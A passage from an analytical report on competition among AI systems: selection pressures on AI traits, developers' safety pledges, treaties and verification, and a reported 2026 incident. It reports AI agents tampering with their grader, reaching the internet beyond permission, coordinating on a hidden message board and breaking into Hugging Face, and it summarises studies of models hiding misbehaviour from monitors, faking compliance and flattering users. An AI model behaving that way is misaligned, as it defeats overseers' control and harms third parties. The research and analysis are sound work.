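The German and European figures come from Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026); the French findings from Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues in *Generative AI*; and the Canadian figures from HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

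European hiring slowed proportionally slightly more for the older group, so the slowdown doesn't look like an effect of AI on young workers in particular. Canadian youth hiring fell most in the jobs where AI was least useful. The Bank of Canada did find that unemployed workers were having more trouble getting jobs highly exposed to AI, but workers weren't losing or leaving those jobs more often than other jobs.

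Together, these studies make mass displacement by late 2026 very unlikely, but an effect on entry-level hiring in some occupations is plausible. Firms can also most easily do without people they haven't hired yet, since they don't have to dismiss anyone.

Some evidence suggests that firms can grow without adding people. In a survey reported by PYMNTS, 57% of small businesses with growing revenue used AI frequently, compared with 29% of those with flat revenue. Six in ten of the businesses that used AI said they were producing more without adding staff. But successful firms may use AI more because they have more money and time to try new tools, and not hiring someone is very different from abandoning a duty to them.

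Employment is also an imperfect measure of leverage. If most people worked as coaches, carers and entertainers for each other, a country could have plenty of jobs even though AI had become almost independent of them. Mohseni recommends monitoring how much of the labour, chips and power used by AI systems still depends on people. A strike by chip engineers or power-station workers would test that dependence far better than a strike by entertainers.

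## Which traits does competition among AI systems favour?

People who have lost their leverage depend on how AI systems are inclined to treat them, and competition could change those inclinations too. Developers copy and build on the systems that succeed and drop the rest, so the traits that help systems succeed become more common. Pessimists expect those traits to include deceit and a drive for power, while optimists expect something closer to friendliness and eagerness to please.

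### Does natural selection apply to AI?

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, none of which requires genes: the members of a population vary, later members inherit features from earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems meet all three conditions for natural selection. There are many different systems, and their users adapt them to different jobs. Developers base each new system on the data, code and methods of earlier ones. Customers adopt some systems much more widely than others. He compares this to web browsers: Chrome was so successful that Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer and later built a browser on the same technology as Chrome.

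Hendrycks then argues that natural selection usually favours selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an animal's genes or a program's design at the expense of others. Such behaviour requires no malice or even intention. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions spare such cubs would soon disappear.

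Suppose two companies use similar AI agents to run their advertising. One tells its agent never to break the law, while the other tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable. If it earns more, other companies will copy it. Selection could also favour agents that persuade their overseers to give them more freedom, or that become so embedded in a power grid or someone's private life that nobody dares switch them off. Hendrycks concludes that it isn't enough for some developers to build altruistic AI, because less altruistic AI will outcompete it.

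His definition of selfishness is very broad, though. It covers an AI that takes over someone's job, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also includes AI that helps people build successors that are more intelligent but harder to understand. Combine harvesters would also count as selfish, since they put farmhands out of work and farmers keep buying more of them. The spread of AI that is "selfish" in this sense may therefore show only that useful AI is spreading.

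### Breeding and going feral

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions but point out that domestic dogs meet them too. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by not breeding from those that bite. Which traits selection favours depends on who controls reproduction, and so far AI developers do. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 copied itself and competed with other models in the wild. Those people had good reason to discard versions that lied or disobeyed.

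Human control over reproduction doesn't guarantee safety. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army might choose the AI systems that kill most effectively. Domesticated animals can also go feral, escaping and breeding without human control. AI would do the same if it copied itself without supervision, and natural selection would then act on the copies if they differed. Most computer viruses don't evolve because their copies are identical. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI evolving without supervision would be very dangerous.

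Researchers disagree about how close AI is to going feral. Boudry's Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) discusses a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who think evolving AI could become dangerous long before it matches human intelligence. This is worth taking seriously because viruses have no intelligence, yet people have eradicated only one human disease, smallpox. But Boudry thinks AI is further from going feral than the three researchers suggest.

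There are also cases in between. House cats live with people, but most choose their own mates. Models that anyone can download are a little like cats, because their developers can't control who copies or modifies them. But the people who modify them choose which versions to keep.

### What customers select for

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, expects selection by users to make AI submissive. Organisms that didn't look after themselves died out, so the survivors have a drive to stay alive and compete. AI systems spread by satisfying their users, which in his view makes them the opposite of selfish. He sees no reason for them to want to dominate anyone, but he expects them to flatter people. He blames chatbots that encouraged users' unhealthy thinking for cases of paranoia, psychosis and suicide.

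Flattery can also help a model last. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. When the company replaced GPT-4o that August, so many users missed its warmth that OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. GPT-4o lasted longer because people liked it, and this kind of selection doesn't require a model to have a survival instinct.

Customers can select only for what they notice, and they may not notice that a pleasing answer is false. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou tested what happens when AI is trained on messages that win over an audience. Two small language models wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Another language model played members of the public, who chose between competing messages, and the researchers trained the first two models on the winning ones. They then used a language model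 to check the trained models' messages for deception and other problems.

| Task | Gain | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Winning votes | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Attracting attention online | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

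This happened even though the models had instructions to be truthful. The figures are relative increases, so most posts may still have been accurate after disinformation nearly tripled. The experiment also doesn't show that the falsehoods caused the extra votes and sales. Training may have made the messages both livelier and less careful, and the audience may have responded only to the liveliness.

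The set-up resembles online advertising to strangers much more than selling software to a bank, which uses the product every day and can cancel the contract. The simulated public couldn't test a claim, return a product or warn other customers. In the long races that Han and colleagues modelled, by contrast, careful firms did well mainly because customers sometimes caught the careless ones. The simulation's results are a good reason to doubt that selection by customers produces honest AI where customers can't check what it tells them.

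### How fast selection works

Suppose a variant makes up 1% of all AI systems and multiplies 5% faster per generation than the rest. Its ratio to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and rises by 5% each generation, so the variant reaches half of the population after

ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94 generations

If a generation is one cycle of training and release, and each cycle lasts three months, this takes about 24 years. The table shows how the time depends on the size of the advantage.

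| Advantage per generation | Generations needed | At three months each | At one day each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 462 | 115 years | 15 months |
| 5% | 94 | 24 years | 3 months |
| 20% | 25 | 6 years | 4 weeks |
| 100% | 7 | 20 months | 1 week |

In a ten-year takeoff with a new generation every three months, a variant that starts with 1% of the market needs an advantage of about 12% per generation to reach half. Only large differences between systems could change the market much in that time.

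Hendrycks expects AI eventually to modify itself hundreds or thousands of times an hour, so 94 generations would take less than an hour. But selection can act on a trait only after the trait has affected which systems succeed, and that takes time. For example, if a trait helps an AI system win yearly contracts, selection can act on it only once a year, however often the software changes.

Imitation can be much quicker. If one developer discovers that flattery sells, its rivals can all copy the idea in their next release. Boudry and Friederich think this copying is a reason to doubt the comparison with natural selection, because it mixes lineages that would stay separate in most animals. But copying doesn't make harmful traits less likely to spread.

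### Helpfulness as insurance

Helping people usually takes resources, if only computing power, that an AI system could have used to copy itself. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask whether natural selection could still favour helpfulness. In their model, AI systems belong to *lineages*, families that share the same underlying model and infrastructure. A system can either serve people or put all its resources into multiplying, so the self-serving systems multiply faster in most generations.

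But the members of a lineage can also fail together, for example because of a flaw in the model they share. People then have to restore them, and people prefer to restore systems that have served them well. Helpfulness is therefore a slight disadvantage for a lineage in normal times, but it makes the lineage more likely to be restored after a shared failure.

For example, suppose that in a normal generation each self-serving system is replaced by 2 systems and each helpful one by 1.8 on average. After a shared failure, people restore all the helpful systems and none of the self-serving ones. This table shows how much a lineage grows over twenty generations if a shared failure occurs in one of those generations.

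| Helpful share of the lineage | Normal generation | Generation with a failure | Growth over twenty generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | × 2 | × 0 | Dies out |
| 25% | × 1.95 | × 0.25 | 81,000-fold |
| 50% | × 1.9 | × 0.5 | 99,000-fold |
| 75% | × 1.85 | × 0.75 | 89,000-fold |
| 100% | × 1.8 | × 1 | 71,000-fold |

The lineage that never helps anyone grows fastest until the failure wipes it out. The half-helpful lineage ends up largest, even if none of the systems understands why. Its advantage also depends on people favouring the systems that helped them. If helpful AI merely makes people richer and they spend more on AI of every kind, the self-serving lineages benefit just as much.

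Four quantities determine how much helpfulness selection favours in the model:

- *p* is the chance of a shared failure in each generation.
- *c* is the fraction of its resources that a system gives up by helping.
- *s* is people's accuracy. They restore a helpful system with probability *s* and a self-serving one, by mistake, with probability 1 − *s*.
- *h* is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it.

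The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has a helpful share of

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and never more than 100%. This gives two thresholds. People must choose accurately enough, and AI must be bad enough at repairing itself. If helping costs 10% of a system's resources, the thresholds are as follows.

| Chance of a shared failure | Largest possible helpful share | Accuracy needed if AI can't repair itself | Self-repair that ends helpfulness even if people never err |
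|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 92% | 10% of people's ability |
| 2% | 20% | 86% | 20% |
| 5% | 50% | 74% | 53% |

This kind of insurance is worth less when failures are rarer. Selection can also weaken it, because a lineage could put resources into learning to repair itself instead of helping people. In the model, once self-repair gives more protection for the same resources, selection eliminates helpfulness altogether. Even if self-repair never improves, each system may gain less from having helped as a growing number of AI systems share the same human repair crews.

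These thresholds apply if people do nothing for AI except restore it. If they also reward helpful systems in normal times, and the reward makes up for the growth lost by helping, selection favours complete helpfulness. If people judge correctly 90% of the time whether a system is helpful, and helping reduces its growth by 10%, a reward worth 12.5% of its normal growth is enough. This is the breeders' case, and it describes today's market much better because customers pay for AI services every month. The insurance would matter more if AI could multiply without paying customers.

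Selection would act very slowly. Lo and Zhao simulated what happens after people stop controlling which systems multiply. Average helpfulness stayed at 87% or more over the next 50 AI generations (about 25 years), although its long-run level was between 20% and 48%. The median time to get close to that level was between 600 and 2,200 generations, or about 300 to 1,100 years. They regard their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts. But the delay suggests that good behaviour by AI systems in the first years after people lose control could be a misleading sign of how they will behave later.

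### Why careful choosing erodes

People have to make an effort to tell helpful AI from self-serving AI, and much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a careful check costs one customer $10 and makes AI slightly better for 1,000 customers, a benefit worth 5 cents to each. The check produces $50 of benefit in total but leaves the customer who makes it $9.95 worse off, so each customer would rather leave it to somebody else.

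Lo and Zhao show how this could undo the advantage of helpfulness. Suppose there is a 2% chance of failure, helping carries a 10% penalty, and AI can't repair itself. If careful people never make a mistake and careless people choose at random, careful people must make at least 71% of the choices before selection favours any helpfulness. If both groups benefit equally from helpful AI, careful people always do worse because they bear the burden of the checks. Their numbers shrink until helpfulness disappears too.

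In the model, children inherit carefulness, and careful people have fewer children because being careful takes effort. The resulting decline in carefulness would take far longer than any takeoff. A similar decline could happen faster if companies see that rivals save money by skipping checks and do the same.

Careful choice of AI systems can survive if enough buyers practise it at the start and they keep enough of the benefit. Buyers get little of the benefit of testing whether a system harms strangers, but a public agency could run those tests for everyone, much as food inspectors check restaurant kitchens for diners.

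### When harsh penalties backfire

Developers or governments could also restrict self-serving systems, for example by limiting how many copies may run. Lo and Zhao compare four kinds of system under such a penalty. Self-serving systems don't change their behaviour. Compliant systems really help people, which reduces their growth by 10%. Fakers lose 15% of their growth by working to look helpful to inspectors, and escapers lose 20% by working to multiply where nobody can restrict them. Inspectors misjudge 10% of the self-serving and compliant systems, while fakers and escapers always avoid the penalty. The table shows how fast each kind grows, where 1 is the growth of a system with no such losses or penalties.

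| Growth lost as a penalty | Self-serving | Compliant | Faker | Escaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Compliant systems grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. If it is milder, self-serving systems grow faster despite the penalty. If it is harsher, compliant systems lose so much to mistaken punishment that systems that fake compliance overtake them.

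Better inspection would help more than harsher punishment. If inspectors never punished compliant systems by mistake, even the harshest penalty would do no harm. Making compliance harder to fake would also help. If faking it reduced a system's growth by 20% instead of 15%, fakers would never overtake compliant systems, which keep 81% of their growth even under the maximum penalty.

Boudry and Friederich doubt that AI would evolve to deceive its breeders. They argue that only an already selfish system would have a reason to hide its selfishness, and that deceit could evolve only if developers missed each small step towards it. But the fakers in this model don't need a motive. Some systems may happen to behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, and harsh penalties then help them spread. The model does assume that inspectors never get better at spotting them.

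Something similar has already happened in training. Lo and Zhao cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models continued to misbehave but hid it.

Mohseni concludes that whether alignment lasts depends on how much AI systems lose by being misaligned. He assumes that the variants that keep the most resources spread fastest. A variant that leaves people a tenth of its resources then spreads more slowly than one that leaves them nothing, unless the second variant loses at least a tenth of its resources on average as a result. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take away 30% of their resources, the average loss is 15%, and the aligned variant survives. If monitors catch only 30% of them, the average loss is 9%, and misaligned variants take over. Customers who leave and developers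 who retire a system can also impose such losses.

The monitors may be AI systems from the same population. Mohseni assumes that misaligned monitors never catch misaligned variants, so detection gets worse as those variants spread. In the example with a 15% loss, misaligned variants die out if they start at less than a third of the population and take over if they start at more. He therefore recommends monitors from outside the population. These could be hard to find if a few companies make all the capable models. The need for outside monitors also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's hope that AI can help people detect deception in other AI.

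### Do AI agents cooperate over generations?

A few experiments have let strategies spread through groups of language models. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes studied ten generations of twelve agents. Agents could give resources to one another, and the recipient got twice what the donor gave. Donors could see how the recipient had behaved before. The richest half survived each generation, and new agents replaced the rest and could draw on the survivors' strategies.

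A generous group could grow rich in this game, but an agent that only took could do even better at the group's expense. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended up much richer than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than groups of GPT-4o. When agents could pay to punish each other, only the Claude groups became richer still. Results also varied between groups of the same model. The same selection pressure therefore led to different outcomes depending on the starting conditions, which counts against any simple claim that competition makes AI selfish or cooperative.

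Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran evolutionary tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025). Players repeatedly faced a choice like that between care and haste, and successful strategies became more common. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and punished hostile ones. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which was disastrous for them against hostile players. All of these models could survive in some tournaments, so neither approach was clearly the best in every tournament.

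These games resemble real markets only loosely. The agents competed for points rather than customers, and no developer decided which models to retrain or withdraw. Companies have also since replaced all the models in the generational experiment with far more capable ones.

Agents that cooperate well with each other may still harm people. A July 2026 test ended with OpenAI's models breaking into another firm's systems. According to Lo and Zhao, about 1,200 agents in the test put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them joined the break-in.

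## Can competitors hold back or agree on limits?

A developer can hold back alone or agree with its rivals that they will all hold back. Holding back alone may give the lead to less careful companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have published promises about what they will do when their models become dangerous, and both have since made some of those promises depend on what their rivals do.

### OpenAI's exit clause

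OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability. A "High" model would make a known kind of severe harm much more likely, for example by helping someone with basic scientific training to make a known biological weapon. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises not to release a "High" model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A "Critical" model could cause severe harm in an unprecedented way, and OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place even while developing one.

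The exit clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival did and judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

OpenAI reasons that a careless release elsewhere raises the risk to everyone and limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. That makes sense for one company, but the added risks accumulate when many companies reason this way. Suppose the first careless release creates a 10% risk of disaster and each further one adds half a percentage point. Each later developer could honestly call its own addition negligible, but twenty such releases would double the risk to 20%.

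OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival keeps it from becoming the least careful developer, but its minimum standard still depends on how careful that developer is. If every company adopted the same clause, one reckless developer could lower the standard for all of them. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when the framework appeared. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

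### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 promise was stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

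Anthropic removed this promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

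In a post published with the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials were more informative but took so long that stronger models were available before they ended.
- **Politics.** Anthropic had hoped that clear signs of danger would persuade governments to act. Governments had instead come to care more about competitiveness and growth.
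- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** A RAND report had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The old policy did push Anthropic to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require leading developers to publish such policies. But Anthropic also says that the burden of its safeguards was manageable. The episode is therefore decent evidence that one company can raise standards when the burden is small, and it offers little evidence about what happens when caution would make a company lose its lead.

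Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations. These involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. This table lists the promises, and its last row shows the situation they don't cover.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
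| Every competitor with such a model has clearly made a strong case for safety | To delay until it is at least as careful as they are |
| A competitor clearly has a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close behind and may be careless | Nothing about delay |

The last row describes a close race, which is when developers have the strongest reason to cut precautions in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks pausing is appropriate. This is weaker than a promise, because a rival deciding whether to slow down can't count on Anthropic to pause.

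The second row is more useful. It resembles the strategy in Han and colleagues' model of starting out careful and then copying a rival's last move. If all the leading companies adopted it, and each could see that the others were careful, none would need to fear losing the race by being careful. Its weakness is that it depends on evidence about competitors, and Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough to tell which situation it is in.

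The change also damaged trust somewhat. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reasonably asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. Anthropic withdrew its promise before any developer had been forced to pause while others raced ahead, so nobody will find out whether the promise would have held. A company that can rewrite its own promise has the same commitment problem as a rising state, even if the company is sincere when it makes the promise.

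Outsiders can now see more of what Anthropic does, though. It promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In some cases outside experts will review the report with few or no redactions, and they may publish their disagreements. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has had the power to request such a review and to approve or reject the reviewers. The reviewers can embarrass Anthropic but can't stop it from releasing a model.

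### Joint promises in 2026

Anthropic wrote in February that the best solution would probably be for third parties to decide whether each leading developer had made an adequate case for safety. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something similar in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them and then coordinate on the pace of progress. He also wanted countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

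Two rivals had promised to let outsiders watch them, but neither had promised to slow down. This could still be a useful first step, because evaluators could supply the evidence that Anthropic's conditional promises depend on, but only if they were free to tell other companies or the public what they saw. The main penalty for breaking the pledge would be damage to the company's reputation.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with Amodei. He implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). An agreement would be unnecessary if companies reliably did this on their own, but a company can end a voluntary delay whenever a rival gets too close.

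An agreement among a few leading companies to slow down can gain some time, but probably not years, unless it includes everyone close behind. Suppose the leaders halve their speed while an outsider seven months behind keeps going at the old speed. The outsider catches up after fourteen months, or after seven if the leaders stop completely. Outsiders that depend on copying the leaders would slow down too, so an agreement might last longer than this.

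On 29 September 2026, Meta did sign a broader agreement with the White House, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). These terms concern how carefully the companies work and don't limit how fast they move. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and although the auditors could discover a breach, no court could punish it.

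The United States and China have promised each other even less. After a summit in September, the American government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack. But an agreement to talk doesn't limit either country's AI, so inspectors would have nothing to check, and a government that quit would lose only the talks.

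### What made older agreements hold

Assadi gives several examples of rivals who cooperated without a ruler forcing them to. The clearest is the fishing community of Alanya, in Turkey, which the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied. In the 1970s its fishers limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered spots, far enough apart that boats didn't interfere with each other. Each fisher drew lots for a starting spot and then moved one spot along every day, so over the year everyone fished every spot.

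The fishers enforced the system themselves. It worked well partly because anyone who cheated had to be in somebody else's spot, where the person whose turn it was would find him. Checking therefore took no extra effort, and the person best placed to catch a cheat also had the most reason to complain.

AI developers can't easily check whether their rivals are keeping to an agreement. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, but they can't show whether its computers are training a dangerous model or serving customers. A developer that broke an agreement would harm its rivals, and they might not find out for months.

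International agreements can also work on a global scale. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It helped that few companies made CFCs and that those companies could develop substitutes, so people did not have to give up refrigerators. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and richer members later helped poorer ones pay for the change.

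A limit on the most powerful AI would require a bigger sacrifice, because such AI has no substitute. Narrower limits look more like the CFC case. For example, a ban on AI that helps design biological weapons would still let developers sell almost everything customers want.

Nuclear inspection is a less encouraging precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries obtain civilian nuclear power and withholds its help from those it finds trying to build weapons in violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This bargain works on countries that want reactors more than bombs, but it failed with North Korea, which left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Assadi points out that bodies like the agency mostly can't use force and have to rely on weak rewards and penalties.

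An AI agency could offer a similar deal, giving countries access to advanced chips or models if they accepted inspectors. That might appeal to a country with no hope of building the best AI itself. But the United States and China, whose restraint matters most, need such help the least.

### Could anything replace an agreement?

Assadi thinks three conditions could let people choose their future despite competition: strong coordination, a world government, and a defence so strong that a society can ignore its rivals.

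A world government isn't impossible. Assadi observes that life and human societies have both tended to form larger units over time, from single cells to animals and from small bands to superpowers. National elites may also be converging. Very different countries have adopted similar rules on human cloning, for example. The push toward world government could also come from somewhere unexpected. Someone in the year 600 who wondered whether the Persians or the Byzantines would rule the whole Middle East would not have considered Islam, which did not exist yet.

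Still, no state has ever ruled the world, and the great powers seem unlikely to give up their armies within a takeoff of a few years. But companies in the same country already have a government above them that could impose the same rules on them all, so none would have to worry that a domestic rival would ignore the rules. The laws that Anthropic says its old policy helped inspire do a little of this, although they mostly require developers to publish and follow their own safety plans.

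National governments hesitate to go further partly because they fear other countries. A country whose nuclear weapons were certain to survive any attack could let a rival's AI pull ahead without fearing invasion, so it could restrain its own companies, though it might still worry about losing wealth and influence. A company has no similar protection against losing its customers to competitors. Strong defence could therefore help with an AI race only if governments used the security it gave them to regulate.

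Assadi thinks it is unclear whether technology will favour defence in the long run. If takeoff happens in the next decade or so, an agreement between a few governments, each binding its own companies, seems the most realistic of these possibilities.

### How AI could help rivals to agree

AI could make such agreements easier to reach. Some negotiations fail because people misjudge the consequences. Assadi suggests that German, Russian and Austrian leaders might have avoided the First World War if they had foreseen how large it would become. AI assistants could help leaders think through the consequences, and they wouldn't get tired or lose their tempers.

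A harder problem is proving something without giving away a secret. The United States might want to show that its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack, but the evidence could help an enemy find them. Cryptographers have invented *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Perhaps a developer could one day use one to prove that it had kept a training run below an agreed size, without revealing how it trained the model.

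An AI negotiator could do something similar for secrets that are harder to express mathematically. Each side would show it everything, and it would announce only the terms of a deal or a yes or no. Both sides would then erase it, whereas a human mediator would remember both countries' war plans. In 1904, Japan could have let such a negotiator study its plans and tell Russia only that the odds were close to even.

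Both sides would have to trust the negotiator, and Assadi gives an example of how that trust could be abused. The 2015 Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, used a nuclear disarmament scenario. The program was supposed to check whether an object matched a real warhead. The winner changed how many bytes of data the program used, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass. A country could have used this to get credit for dismantling fake warheads while keeping its real ones.

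The winning program had to look harmless to experts who read its code. Modern AI systems are much harder to read, even for the people who build them. Assadi therefore doubts the popular idea that advanced AI systems will cooperate easily by showing each other their code. AI might improve deception as much as detection, and he thinks it is too early to be confident about which will prove more effective.

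Reliable lie detectors would help in another way, by letting a leader show that she would carry out a threat or that she knew of no secret AI project. Such detectors don't exist yet, and they could only reveal what the speaker believed, so a president whose generals had hidden a project from him would pass the test.

### Making it expensive to cheat

Detection achieves little unless something happens to the cheat. Jon Hovi and colleagues, whom Assadi cites, proposed that countries joining a climate treaty should pay a large deposit in advance and lose it if they break the rules. This avoids having to collect a fine from a government that refuses to pay. A deposit deters cheating if

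deposit > gain from cheating / chance of getting caught

If cheating is worth $20 billion to an AI developer and inspectors catch half of all cheats, the deposit must be more than $40 billion. If they catch only one cheat in ten, it must be more than $200 billion, which few companies could afford. Better inspection therefore makes the required deposit much smaller.

No deposit is large enough to deter cheating if the prize is control of the world, since the winner could take the money back. Deposits suit a gradual transition, in which each step is worth a limited amount. Once a single step could be decisive, the parties would need a way to stop a cheater by force. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have imagined "treaty bots", robots that rivals build together to enforce an agreement. The bots would need to be strong enough to overcome either side, and the disarmament contest shows why each side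 would worry about who had written the bots' code.

Growing wealth could also make rivals more willing to compromise. Assadi reports an argument by the researcher Ben Garfinkel that richer people have more to take from each other but value each extra dollar less. Suppose that a leader's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, and that death is as bad for her as living at bare subsistence. If she has *w* times what she needs for subsistence, she will fight to double her wealth only when her risk of death is below

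log 2 / log 2*w*

She will accept a risk of up to 23% at ten times subsistence, but only 9% at a thousand times. A gradual takeoff that made everyone rich could therefore make people more cautious. But this depends on human psychology. An AI system, or a company that always seeks to grow, might value its trillionth dollar as much as its first.

### Negotiating in time

Most of these tools don't exist yet, and there may not be much time to build them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers what would have happened if the past century's technology had arrived ten times faster while people had stayed the same. In that scenario, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

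AI advisers could speed up the analysis, but people would still need time to read the advice, argue about it and get a treaty through parliament. Anthropic's laboratory trials had much the same problem, since their subject was out of date before the trials ended.

Some agreements also get harder to reach as the transition goes on. Two countries that each think they might win may both prefer a promise to share the benefits, but once one of them is clearly ahead, it has less reason to sign. The best time to make such a deal is therefore before either country is clearly ahead, when the danger also seems least urgent.

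### The same tools in a ruler's hands

Any tool that helps rivals keep an agreement could also help a ruler stay in power. If a lie detector could prove a president's honesty to a foreign government, a dictator could use it to test every officer in his army for disloyalty. A robot that enforced a treaty without taking bribes could enforce a curfew in the same way.

Assadi describes how AI might let a society preserve its values indefinitely. AI officials wouldn't age, they could have exact backup copies, and their owners could reset them if their goals began to drift. If medicine could also stop human ageing, a ruler would never need a successor. This would count as humanity choosing its future in his sense, even if only a very small part of humanity chose it. The danger is *lock-in*, where people can no longer change the arrangement they live under.

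To prevent this, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. This would make it harder for anyone to seize control, but also harder to agree on limits. If every party wants to inspect every other, two parties need 2 inspections and ten parties need 90. A central inspectorate could cover ten parties with ten inspections, but whoever captured it would know every party's secrets.

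Some treaty designs are less risky. Inspectors could count chips and examine computers without questioning anyone about their loyalty. A treaty could also expire after a few years, so that bad terms wouldn't last forever. But an expiry date brings back the commitment problem, since a party that had grown much stronger by then could refuse to renew.

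## Do early failures lead to correction in time?

Rivals who won't agree to limits in advance may still accept them after something goes wrong. The case for gradual change relies on this, because its main promise is that people will learn from small failures before large ones happen. For that to work, somebody has to notice the failure and trace it to the right cause, and people have to act before they depend too heavily on what failed. The events of 2026 are the best test of this so far.

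### A break-in and its warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Some of the agents got stuck and searched for answers on the internet, which they weren't supposed to be able to reach. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to.

The first signs had appeared two months earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI's own account, except for the June alarm, which Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

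| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note where other agents can read it |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using this message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, but staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5–8 July | After an outage, the security team closes some gaps, which also wipes the message board |
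| 8 July | The agents have a new message board |
| 11 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | Another alarm leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
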